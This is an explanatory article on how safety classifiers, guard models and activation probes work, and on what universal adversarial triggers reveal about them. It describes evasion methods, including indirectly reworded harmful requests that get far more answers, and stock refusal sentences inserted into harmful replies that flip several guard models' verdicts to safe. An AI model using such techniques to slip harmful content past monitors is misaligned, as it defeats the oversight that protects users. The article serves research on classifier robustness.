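# What universal triggers reveal about the features safety classifiers use

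## How safety classifiers work and what they might be reading

A safety classifier is any component of an AI system that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots place these classifiers around and inside their models to keep people from getting help with weapons, hacking or abuse, without turning away everyone who asks about chemistry or computer security. The classifiers learn the distinction from labelled examples, and nobody writes down the rule they end up with. It is therefore an open question whether a verdict depends on what a text asks for or on some feature of its wording that correlated with harm in the examples. The question arises partly because of universal triggers, which are short texts that push a classifier to the same verdict when added to almost any input.

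### Guard models, probes and refusals

A guard model is a separate language model that developers train to label prompts or replies from their text. Mistral, a French AI company, released one called Shieldstral in August 2026. Its input has three parts, according to the technical report *Shieldstral* (2026): an instruction that fixes the context and the strictness, a yes/no question (for instance whether the content promotes violence), and the content, which may be a prompt, a reply, both together or an image. The model computes one number for "yes" and another for "no", and a formula turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

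s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 0, the score is about 0.88, which is above the default cut-off of 0.5, so the verdict is yes. Operators can also set their own cut-off or rank texts by score, as Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out.

An activation probe is much smaller than a guard model, and its input is the internal numbers that a chat model produces while processing a prompt, not text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on the findings when it deployed such probes in Gemini, its main chat model. The probe takes the numbers from one layer in the middle of the model, reduces them to a single score and compares that score with a threshold. Gemini has already done most of the computation, so the probe adds very little.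 The best probes performed about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Guard models and probes that check another model's inputs or outputs in deployment are both called monitors.

A chat model can be trained to decline some requests without a separate component. Its input is the whole conversation, including any standing instructions from the company (the system prompt), and its reply serves as the label. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, reports tests of this mechanism with the production probes switched off. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the replies to harmful requests gave no help with the harm, and the model declined none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. With the consumer website's system prompt, 99.53% of the replies to harmful requests gave no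 such help, and the model declined 0.34% of the harmless ones. A refusal can also be partial. In one test, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading still flagged.

Guard models and probes overlap. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that does a guard model's job using the activations of an ordinary language model. It draws on every layer and adds only 14 million trainable parameters to a model with 4 billion.

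### Inside a language model

Current classifiers of all these kinds depend on transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, usually some dozens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe the running list at each token as part of a shared channel, the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite the stream. It computes an update and adds it:

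stream after the layer = stream before + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and brings over a weighted mix of what the stream holds at those tokens. In "kill the process", for example, the stream at "process" can pick up information about "kill". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on one token at a time. It expands the stream's list of numbers into a longer list, whose entries are the MLP neurons. It then passes each entry through a simple function (the original design sets negative numbers to zero) and mixes the results back down to the stream's length. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score for every token that might come next. Shieldstral's z_yes and z_no are two of those scores.

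The multipliers in all these steps are the model's weights, and training sets their values. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, and a probe takes these as its input.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues explain in their survey, so researchers mostly look for directions rather than for one neuron that responds only to harm. A direction is a fixed combination of many activations that grows or shrinks with a concept. The survey treats the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation and lists a fair number of counterexamples.

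### A direction from two averages

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the mean activation for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful ones. Suppose the stream held two numbers per token instead of thousands. Three harmful prompts give the activations (4, 3), (6, 3) and (5, 6), with a mean of (5, 4). Three harmless prompts give (1, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2), with a mean of (2, 1). The direction is the difference between the means, (3, 3).

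A new prompt's score is the sum of each entry of its activation multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. The harmful mean scores 3×5 + 3×4 = 27 and the harmless mean scores 3×2 + 3×1 = 9, so the cut-off halfway between them is 18. A prompt at (5, 2) scores 21 and counts as harmful. A simple linear probe has the same form, except that a training procedure picks the multipliers. The direction can also be added to activations inside the model, which is called steering. Adding (3, 3) to the activation of a harmless prompt moves it to where the harmful ones lie, and if the output then changes, the direction has some influence on the output. Researchers used the same subtraction to find the refusal direction, along which refused and answered prompts differ.

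Latent Guard, a monitor from earlier research, works similarly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) rebuilt it from the mean activation of 100 harmful prompts and the mean of 100 harmless ones. A new prompt's score is its similarity to the harmful mean minus its similarity to the harmless mean, measured at the last token of the request and averaged over several layers.

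The direction found by subtraction does not necessarily represent harm. Suppose the first number in the example tracks how harmful the request is and the second tracks how bluntly it is worded. If the harmful examples also happened to be blunter, the direction gives both numbers equal weight. The classifier then flags a blunt but harmless prompt at (2, 5), which scores 21, and lets through a softly worded harmful prompt at (5, 0), which scores 15. The axes of real activations are not labeled this way, so a researcher cannot detect the mixture by looking at the direction alone.

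### Scores, thresholds and what gets through

The classifier flags a text when its score is above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

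A classifier can have an excellent AUROC and still miss most harm. Take 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts with these invented scores:

| Score | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 970 |

Pairing each of the 100 harmful prompts with each of the 1,000 harmless ones gives 100,000 pairs. The 30 high-scoring harmful prompts each score above 990 harmless ones, and the other 70 each score above 970, so the harmful prompt scores higher in 97,600 pairs and the AUROC is 0.976. If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold has to be about 0.85, where the classifier flags 10 harmless prompts and only 30 of the harmful ones, a recall of 30%. A threshold of 0.5 would catch every harmful prompt at a false positive rate of 3%, but on a service with a million harmless prompts a day,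 that would raise the number of daily false alarms from 10,000 to 30,000.

Real guard models show the same gap. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chats, then tested it on 647 harmful requests that were deliberately worded indirectly. WildGuard, an openly available guard model, had an AUROC of 0.96 but flagged 54% of the harmful requests. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.85 and flagged 40%.

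Recall also depends on who decided what counts as harmful. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method at Anthropic in which Claude labels its own conversation after each reply. It flagged 78% of the harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate, but "harmful" here meant that a stronger classifier had flagged them, so the figure leaves out any harmful conversations that both missed. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for a strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Jiao and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard reached 95% recall on one standard test set and 63% on another. Part of that difference may come from the labels rather than the guard, since test sets define harm differently.

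### Wording and harm

A surface cue is a property of a text's wording that can change while the meaning stays the same. The simplest cue is a single word, such as "kill". Stock phrases, such as "for educational purposes", are longer runs of words that appear whatever the subject. Format covers layout, capital letters, code blocks and the labels that mark who is speaking. Shieldstral's training randomly varied the labels around prompts and replies so that the model would not depend on any single convention. Tone is whether the writer sounds hostile, pleading or polite.

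Explicitness is harder to pin down because it doesn't depend on any particular word. Karne defines it as how directly a request states its aim, whatever that aim is. "Write my resignation letter" is explicit. "I think it may be time to move on, and I wonder how people usually put that to a manager" has much the same aim but only implies it. Whether such rewording preserves the aim is debatable in any given case, so Karne had two language models and two human annotators check the rewritten requests. Indirect wording greatly reduced refusals. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 340 when they were worded indirectly, counting a request as answered if at least one of eight attempts produced help.

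Harm depends on what a person asks for or what a model supplies, rather than on surface cues such as violent words. The question "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" contains a violent word but asks how to close a program. Replacing "kill" with "stop" removes that cue, and both versions are harmless. If a classifier's verdict changes between them, it is responding to the word.

A prompt and its reply can also differ in whether they are harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of prompts and replies from seven models. At least 93% of the replies to prompts labeled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful reply from any of the models. Guard models fine-tuned to predict whether the whole exchange was harmful scored up to 0.885 (where 1 is perfect) when they had the reply, and between 0.05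 and 0.51 from the prompt alone. A single language model supplied all the labels, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, prompt classifiers and reply classifiers clearly detect different things, and a probe that reads only the prompt cannot determine what the model will write.

Training adjusts a classifier until its verdicts match the labels, so the classifier can learn to rely on any surface cue that predicts them. If most texts with "kill" in the training data are threats, relying on the word gives good results on that data and on any test that resembles it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The weakness shows only when the cue no longer predicts the label, as in the frozen program example.

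Developers know about the problem. For Shieldstral, they paired the same unsafe text with two questions, so that a violent text gets "yes" when the question is about violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category. A classifier that only detected unsafe-sounding text would get one of the two wrong. A classifier that relied on a cue specific to violence would still get both right, so the method removes only some shortcuts.

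Researchers disagree about how far shortcuts explain the behaviour of safety classifiers. Some hold that classifiers rely on surface cues, so their verdicts follow the wording even when it does not match the harm. Others hold that language models represent harm itself, separately from wording and from the decision to refuse. A third view is that models do represent harm, but the representation is mixed with wording, so the same request registers as less harmful when it is phrased softly. A classifier that correctly labels a question about killing a frozen program as harmless may represent what the request is for, or it may only have learned that "process" after "kill" goes with the harmless label.

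## What a trigger that works on any input can show

A classifier's verdict on one text, such as the question about a frozen process, has too many possible explanations to show what the classifier relies on. An attack on one text has the same weakness, because the words that flip the verdict may work only alongside the other words in that text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead searched for universal triggers, which are strings that work on any input. These triggers are a security problem because anyone can copy and paste them. They are also useful for research, because a string that works on any input probably exploits a general pattern in the model.

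The models in these experiments rated film reviews, classified how two sentences relate, answered questions about a paragraph or continued a text. None was a safety classifier, but inferring a feature from a trigger works the same way for guard models and refusals, and has the same weaknesses.

### Averaging over a dataset

Wallace and colleagues defined the trigger as the text that minimizes the expected loss toward a target label over a whole dataset:

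trigger = argmin over t_adv of E_{t ~ T} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here t is a text from the dataset T, and (t_adv; t) is the same text with a candidate trigger in front of it. The model's prediction is f(t_adv; t), and ỹ is the target label. The loss L is low when the model gives the target label a high probability, and E is the average over the texts.

Averaging the loss over many texts removes effects that are particular to each one. Suppose one candidate word lowers the loss by 3 on one review in a hundred, because it forms a stock phrase with that review's first word, and has no effect on the others. It lowers the average loss by only 0.03. Another word that lowers the loss by 0.5 on every review lowers the average by 0.5, so the search selects that word instead. Wallace and colleagues also tested triggers on texts not used in the search, which rules out triggers that fit only the texts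 used to find them.

### Trigger words and dataset artifacts

The clearest result came from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Each pair is labelled by whether the first sentence makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). When Wallace and colleagues put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model labelled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. Without the trigger, it labelled 89.46% of them correctly.

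There was already reason to suspect the dataset. Earlier research had found that a model can reach 67% accuracy on SNLI from the second sentence alone, as Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) recall in *MINIMAL*, even though the label is about how the two sentences relate. Some words in the second sentence must therefore give the label away. Wallace and colleagues looked for them with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

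PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

In an invented set of 1,000 texts, 500 are labelled unsafe, and one word occurs in 50 texts, 48 of them unsafe. If the word and the label were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 of the texts. The actual share is 0.048, which is 1.92 times as high, so the PMI is log2(1.92), or about 0.94 bits. The maximum here is 1 bit, for a word that occurs only in unsafe texts. A word that occurs just twice could reach that maximum by chance, so Wallace and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts. The rare word's counts then become 102 unsafe and 100 safe, while the common word's become 148 and 102, so the common word scores much higher.

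"Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI, and the nine other contradiction triggers that Wallace and colleagues listed all ranked above the 97th percentile. The match was weaker for entailment, where four of the ten trigger words ranked below the 70th percentile. Wallace and colleagues then took high-PMI words directly from the data and tested them as triggers. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the second sentence cut accuracy on entailment examples to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. This is better evidence than the ranking, because the choice of words did not depend on the model's responses.

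Singla and colleagues used no data. They used the model's scores to select words that it strongly associated with each label, and built artificial texts from those words. Triggers that worked on the artificial texts also worked on real ones, and a single word cut entailment accuracy from 90.95% to under 0.6%. "Nobody" appeared again. The association is therefore in the model's weights as well as in the dataset. But the overlap between the model's associations and the dataset's is far from complete. Across three datasets, the words in the artificial texts had average PMI percentiles of about 68 to 82, where randomly chosen words would average about 50. As triggers, they cut accuracy from 91% to under 10% for some pairs of labels and left it at 65% or more for others.

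A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when a search finds no universal trigger. In the SNLI experiments, triggers rarely pushed a model toward entailment, and accuracy on contradiction examples fell by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap between two sentences it was not written for, so it cannot exploit that shortcut. A guard model could similarly rely on whether a reply repeats words from the prompt, and no universal trigger would reveal it.

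### Where word association was not enough

The results were less clear for reading comprehension, where the model had to pick the answer to a question out of a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues put a fixed wrong answer in front of every paragraph, such as "january 2014" for "when" questions, and counted how often the model picked it. They tried the wrong answer alone, with optimized words around it, and with words that have a high PMI with real answers to that type of question. For the high-PMI version, they made twenty random combinations and reported the best.

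| Question type | Planted answer alone | With high-PMI words | With optimized words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

Except on "who" questions, the high-PMI words added almost nothing, partly because word order mattered. "Because" has the highest PMI of any word before the answer to a "why" question, and the optimized "why" trigger contains it, but shuffling the words around the planted answer cut that trigger's success from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%. The type of question was another reason. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% of the time for "why". The model seems to have relied on whether text resembled an answer of the right type. That feature is more abstract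 than a list of words, and nobody could have identified it from the trigger without the extra experiments.

A trigger for GPT-2, an early text generator, also depended on more than its most conspicuous word, which names an ethnic group. With the full six-token trigger, 63% of the model's outputs were explicitly racist, compared with 2% when only that word was used.

### Sufficient cues and necessary cues

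Even a trigger that works every time shows only that a cue is enough to produce a verdict. Whether ordinary verdicts depend on the cue is a separate matter. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, gave each property its own definition:

sufficiency = P(adding the word produces the verdict | word absent, verdict absent)

necessity = P(replacing the word removes the verdict | word present, verdict present)

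A cue's sufficiency and necessity can both be estimated on variations of a given sentence. A universal trigger is a cue whose sufficiency is close to 1 across a whole dataset, but its success doesn't show how necessary it is.

High sufficiency and low necessity go with different mistakes. Balkır and colleagues measured both scores in six hate-speech classifiers, using openly hateful sentences about women or Muslims. In one classifier, the two group names had similar necessity (0.82 for "women" and 0.89 for "Muslims"), but sufficiency was 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims". That classifier labelled 2% of neutral or friendly sentences about women as hateful, and 78% of those about Muslims. The classifier with the lowest necessity scores for the group names labelled 37% of hostile remarks about objects as abusive, while the one with the highest scores labelled none of them hateful.

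The invented PMI example shows that a cue can be sufficient for a classifier to flag a text without being necessary. Suppose a classifier flags every text that contains the word, and also flags all 500 unsafe texts. Only 48 of the unsafe texts contain the word, so the classifier must flag the other 452 because of something else. An unreadable trigger is the extreme case, because it never occurs in ordinary text. Testing whether a cue is necessary requires removing it from real harmful texts and checking whether the verdict changes. In Karne's experiment, which was a test of this type, making harmful requests less explicit led to far fewer refusals.

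### Text that nobody would write

Many triggers are strings of unrelated words. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) report that the words in one of Wallace and colleagues' triggers for film reviews had an average frequency of 14, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. A model has had little training on words that rare, and even less on combinations of them. The trigger may therefore produce internal states that normal text never does, and a failure in those states would reveal little about how the model classifies normal text. Deleting words can cause the same problem, so Balkır and colleagues had a language model fill the gaps with plausible text.

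The simplest control is to insert ordinary text of the same length in the same place. If the verdict changes just as often, the trigger's content does not explain the change. The planted answers in the reading comprehension experiment come close to such a control. On "when" questions, the planted date alone succeeded about two-thirds as often as the full trigger, so most of the effect occurred without the trigger words.

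A readable trigger is a more direct test of the worry about strange internal states. Song and colleagues restricted their search to phrases that a text generator could plausibly produce. Without a trigger, their classifier labeled 89.00% of positive reviews correctly. An unreadable trigger of eight words reduced that to 15.51%, and a readable one reduced it to 26.95%. For negative reviews, accuracy fell from 82.57% to 2.85% with the unreadable trigger and 8.55% with the readable one. Most of the effect therefore remains when the trigger resembles English. The readable phrases were still odd, though, and people judged only 44% of the texts containing them to be natural, compared with 83% of real texts.

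Readable triggers, however, can change the meaning of the text they are added to. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) attacked a model that checks claims against evidence. Their most damaging triggers changed the model's verdict from "supports" to "refutes", but they also reversed the meaning of the claim, so the new verdict may well have been correct. The triggers became weaker when the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning.

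Taking cue words from the data makes a trigger less strange, because the words occur in normal text and a researcher can count how often. But they can still change what the text means. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) put three frequent words from negative film reviews in front of positive ones, and accuracy fell from 91% to 38%. An optimized trigger lowered it to 9%, so the frequent words alone produced nearly two-thirds of that drop. However, one of the three words was "bad", and a review that opens with "bad" really is somewhat more negative. Wallace and colleagues had excluded sentiment words from their film-review triggers for this reason. With a safety classifier, the equivalent mistake would be to add a sentence that gives a request a harmless purpose and then call the changed verdict an error. Refusal phrases inserted into a reply need the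 same scrutiny.

### Transfer between models

When a trigger also works on a second model, that suggests it exploits more than one model's quirks. Wallace and colleagues searched for their SNLI triggers on two models, then tried them on a third that represents words differently. Each of the five best triggers cut the third model's accuracy on entailment examples from 90.88% to about 1% or less. All three models had learned from SNLI and would have picked up the same shortcut from it. This kind of transfer shows that the pattern is in the data, but not whether it belongs to the task itself or only to the way the dataset was assembled.

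A better test uses models with different training data. Song and colleagues moved readable triggers between classifiers trained on two separate collections of film reviews, and accuracy fell by 18 to 34 points. The cues were therefore not specific to one collection, although they may still be specific to film reviews. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that transfer was inconsistent among 13 open chat models. Triggers also affect newer classifier designs. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), five tokens cut a small transformer's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%.

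### Real features that people do not notice

Research on images offers an explanation for transfer, and a reason to doubt that "shortcut" and "error" are the right words. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a model misclassify it. Many researchers had treated such cases as defects of the model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they often exploit real regularities in the data. In their definitions, f is a feature (any function that turns an input into a number) and y is the correct label, +1 or −1:

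useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over allowed changes δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The word from the PMI example is such a feature if inserting words counts as an allowed change. Let f be 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, and let y be +1 for unsafe texts and −1 for safe ones. In the original data the average of y · f is (48 − 2)/1000 = 0.046, so the word is useful. In the worst case, an adversary inserts it into every safe text that lacks it, so all 500 contain it and the average becomes (48 − 500)/1000 = −0.452. (Ilyas and colleagues also rescale each feature, which doesn't change the signs.) A classifier that relies on the word is using a real correlation that an adversary can reverse.

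The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, the labels looked wrong. Yet a new model trained only on these images classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The alterations were almost the only link between images and labels, so they must have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a model that relied on their visible content would misclassify normal test images. The new model still got 43.7% right. On this account, attacks transfer between models because different models learn the same non-robust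 features from similar data, meaning patterns that help predict the class but that slight alterations can change.

Not all adversarial examples fit the account. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new model learns nothing useful, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then used what they call adversarial bugs, which are adversarial images designed not to affect retrained copies of the model, and the results dropped to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. Bugs were rarer when larger changes were allowed. When each pixel value could move by at most 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of successful attacks had little effect on retrained copies, compared with 0.2% at 8 steps. Small random rotations, crops and colour changes returned about 86%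 of the bugs to their original label, compared with under 5% of ordinary attacks.

This suggests testing text triggers, too, on a copy of the classifier retrained from a different random start. A trigger that works on thousands of texts but on only one copy of the model is better evidence about that copy than about the training data.

Others doubt that the non-robust patterns deserve to be called features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that Ilyas and colleagues had tested the patterns' usefulness only in models that learn to classify images from labels, and that a real feature should also help under other kinds of training. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a model packs more features into its activations than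 there are dimensions to keep them apart, so activating one feature disturbs others. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easy the models were to attack. This explanation may be compatible with the one based on non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) presents evidence that training on adversarial examples makes a model drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together, and that the dropped features interfered most with others.

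If a trigger works through interference, its words could shift a safety classifier's harm score without ever having been associated with harm or safety in the training data. A PMI ranking would miss those words, and the trigger would contain no meaningful cue for a researcher to find. Determining which mechanism is at work requires measurements inside the model, which later research on adversarial suffixes has attempted.

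Attacks that must work on many inputs also contain different patterns from attacks made for one. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared changes that work on one photograph with changes that work on many. When magnified, the universal changes made more sense to people. Those aimed at "bird" contained bird-like shapes, whereas the changes for single photographs looked like noise. But the universal changes were less useful for classification. Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with ten classes, and new models reached 74.5% accuracy from single-image changes but only 23.2% from universal ones. When each change had to work on just 16 images, accuracy was 34.3%. The universal changes also transferred less well to other models. Requiring the changes to work on many images therefore made them easier to interpret but removed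 most of the predictive patterns. If text behaves the same way, a universal trigger exposes a few broad cues that a classifier responds to and leaves out much of what it normally uses.

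## The view that classifiers read surface cues

Universal triggers expose broad cues, and the simplest account of safety classifiers is that they rely mostly on such cues. The best evidence for this view comes from guard models, because some of their training data is public. Researchers can count how often a feature occurs with a label in that data and then test whether the guard model depends on it.

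### Refusals in the training data

WildGuard was trained on the WildGuardMix dataset. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) produced most of its replies by sending each prompt to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. They then had GPT-4 label the replies for refusal and for harm. This method produces many refusals and many answers, but few refusals that also contain something harmful.

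In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the combinations among replies to harmful prompts. They did the same for GR-Train, the training data for GuardReasoner, a family of guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Reply to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
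| Answer, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Answer, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A rule that labeled every refusal unharmful and every answer harmful, regardless of content, would be right for 89.2% of the replies in WildGuardMix and 93.2% of those in GR-Train. In WildGuardMix, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between refusal and the unharmful label is log2(1/0.608), or about 0.72 bits, the maximum possible for a label that applies to 60.8% of replies.

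Part of the gap comes from how Rao and colleagues define compliance. They include replies that refuse and then comply, so a harmful reply that opened with a refusal would fall in the last row of the table. The audit counts labels, so it doesn't show how many harmful replies contain refusal wording.

A correlation in the data also doesn't prove that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested ten patterns that predicted a label in a dataset of sentence pairs. They edited out each pattern and checked whether the model's prediction changed. The BERT model relied on nine of the patterns, and RoBERTa on six. For film reviews, they found no pattern that the models relied on. The imbalance in WildGuardMix could lead a guard to rely on refusals, but it would take an experiment to show that it does.

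### Adding a refusal to a harmful reply

Feng and colleagues took the 282 harmful replies in WildGuard's test set and inserted one sentence into each, leaving the prompt and the rest of the reply unchanged. They used three stock refusals, based on the most frequent refusal expressions in WildGuardMix. As controls they used three other sentences: one that introduces the requested information, one that remarks that the topic involves safety considerations, and "The capital of France is Paris." They tested nine guards from six families and measured how often a correct verdict flipped:

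flip rate = (1/N) × Σ over replies x of [ max over cues p of I_p(x) ]

N is the number of harmful replies. I_p(x) is 1 if the guard labelled reply x harmful before cue p was inserted and unharmful afterwards, and 0 otherwise. A reply counts once if any of the three cues flips it. Replies the guard missed before insertion cannot count, so the flip rate can't exceed the guard's recall without the cues. The following results are for cues placed at the start of the reply.

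| Guard | Recall before insertion | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| LlamaGuard3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| LlamaGuard3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
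| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard did worst, with more than half of the harmful replies it normally caught getting through with at least one of the refusals (37.72 out of 67.38). The controls flipped only about two of the 282, so inserting text is not enough to explain the effect. The other eight guards still caught most of the replies they normally caught, whichever refusal was added. GuardReasoner 1B missed 29% of them and Qwen3Guard 8B missed 7%, so a refusal usually doesn't override whatever produces those guards' verdicts.

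Nvidia's two Nemotron guards were barely more sensitive to refusals than to the controls. Their training data is Aegis2.0 or a dataset derived from it. For *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) added 5,200 safe replies written by another model, which they told to use a range of strategies. Some replies refuse outright, while others offer different help, explain what could go wrong, teach something related or steer the conversation to a safer subject.

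Feng and colleagues see this as consistent with their account, in which lopsided data produces the shortcut. The fit is imperfect, because Ghosh and colleagues also label refusals as safe, so Aegis2.0 keeps the link between refusing and the safe label. But it adds a variety of safe replies, which may make stock refusal phrases less useful for recognizing that label. The guards also differ in their underlying models and in who labelled their data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Ghosh and colleagues trained one guard with the 5,200 replies and one without, and on their own test set the two had almost the same F1 for classifying replies (0.866 and 0.876). In principle, a better test would be to insert refusals into harmful replies and run both guards on them, which would show whether the added data made the difference.

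The makers of LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard haven't published their training data. The small LlamaGuard3 is clearly vulnerable, but the larger models in both families exceed their control rates by only about two percentage points. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the remark about safety considerations alone flipped 3.90% of the replies, nearly as many as the most effective of the three refusals (4.61%). That guard may be responding to cautious language in general. (Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3Guard.)

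Moving the refusal to the middle or end of the reply did not remove the effect. On the Aegis2.0 test set, WildGuard's flip rate was 54.82% with the refusal at the start, 56.35% in the middle and 59.39% at the end. LlamaGuard3 1B's flip rate rose from 8.12% at the start to 39.09% at the end, though its ordinary recall on this test set was only 48.73%. Safety training in chat models mostly affects the first few words they write, whereas a guard classifies the whole reply, so a late refusal can still affect the result. But the reported controls cover only insertions at the start of WildGuard's test replies, so some of the flips in other conditions may not depend on the inserted text being a refusal.

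Smaller guard models were usually more vulnerable. Averaged over both test sets and all three positions, the smaller model's flip rate was higher by 6.27 points for GuardReasoner, 7.46 for LlamaGuard3 and 7.00 for Qwen3Guard. In two individual settings, the larger model had the higher flip rate.

### Switching the shortcut off

If a guard relies on refusals in judging harm, some of its attention heads and MLP neurons must carry that influence. Feng and colleagues looked for them with learned on/off gates. Each head and neuron gets a gate that multiplies its output, while the guard's own weights stay fixed:

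output of the attention heads = Σ over heads h of [ m_h × a_h ]

Here a_h is what head h normally adds to the residual stream, and m_h is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. Each gate has an adjustable number t, and the gate is open when the sigmoid σ(t), which maps t to a value between 0 and 1, is above 0.5. An on/off switch has no useful slope for training, so training adjusts t using the smooth value σ(t) instead.

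The gates define two versions of the guard. The retained branch uses the gates as they are and the complementary branch reverses them, so each component is active in exactly one branch. Suppose one component adds 3 to a harm score when a reply contains harmful instructions, another subtracts 4 when it contains a refusal, and a positive total means harmful. The full guard scores a harmful reply with an inserted refusal at −1 and lets it through. If the retained branch contains only the first component, it scores the reply at 3 and catches it. The complementary branch then contains only the second, scores the reply at −4 and repeats the mistake. Contributions in a real guard do not add up this simply, so the gates have to be learned.

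For most of the guards, training used 300 cases in which an inserted refusal had flipped a correct verdict. The complementary branch learned to reproduce the mistaken outputs. The retained branch learned to reproduce the original guard's outputs on 75 refusals and 75 compliant replies without inserted text. The quantity to minimize was

L = 10 × L_correct(m) + 1 × L_shortcut(1 − m) + 10 × L_sparse

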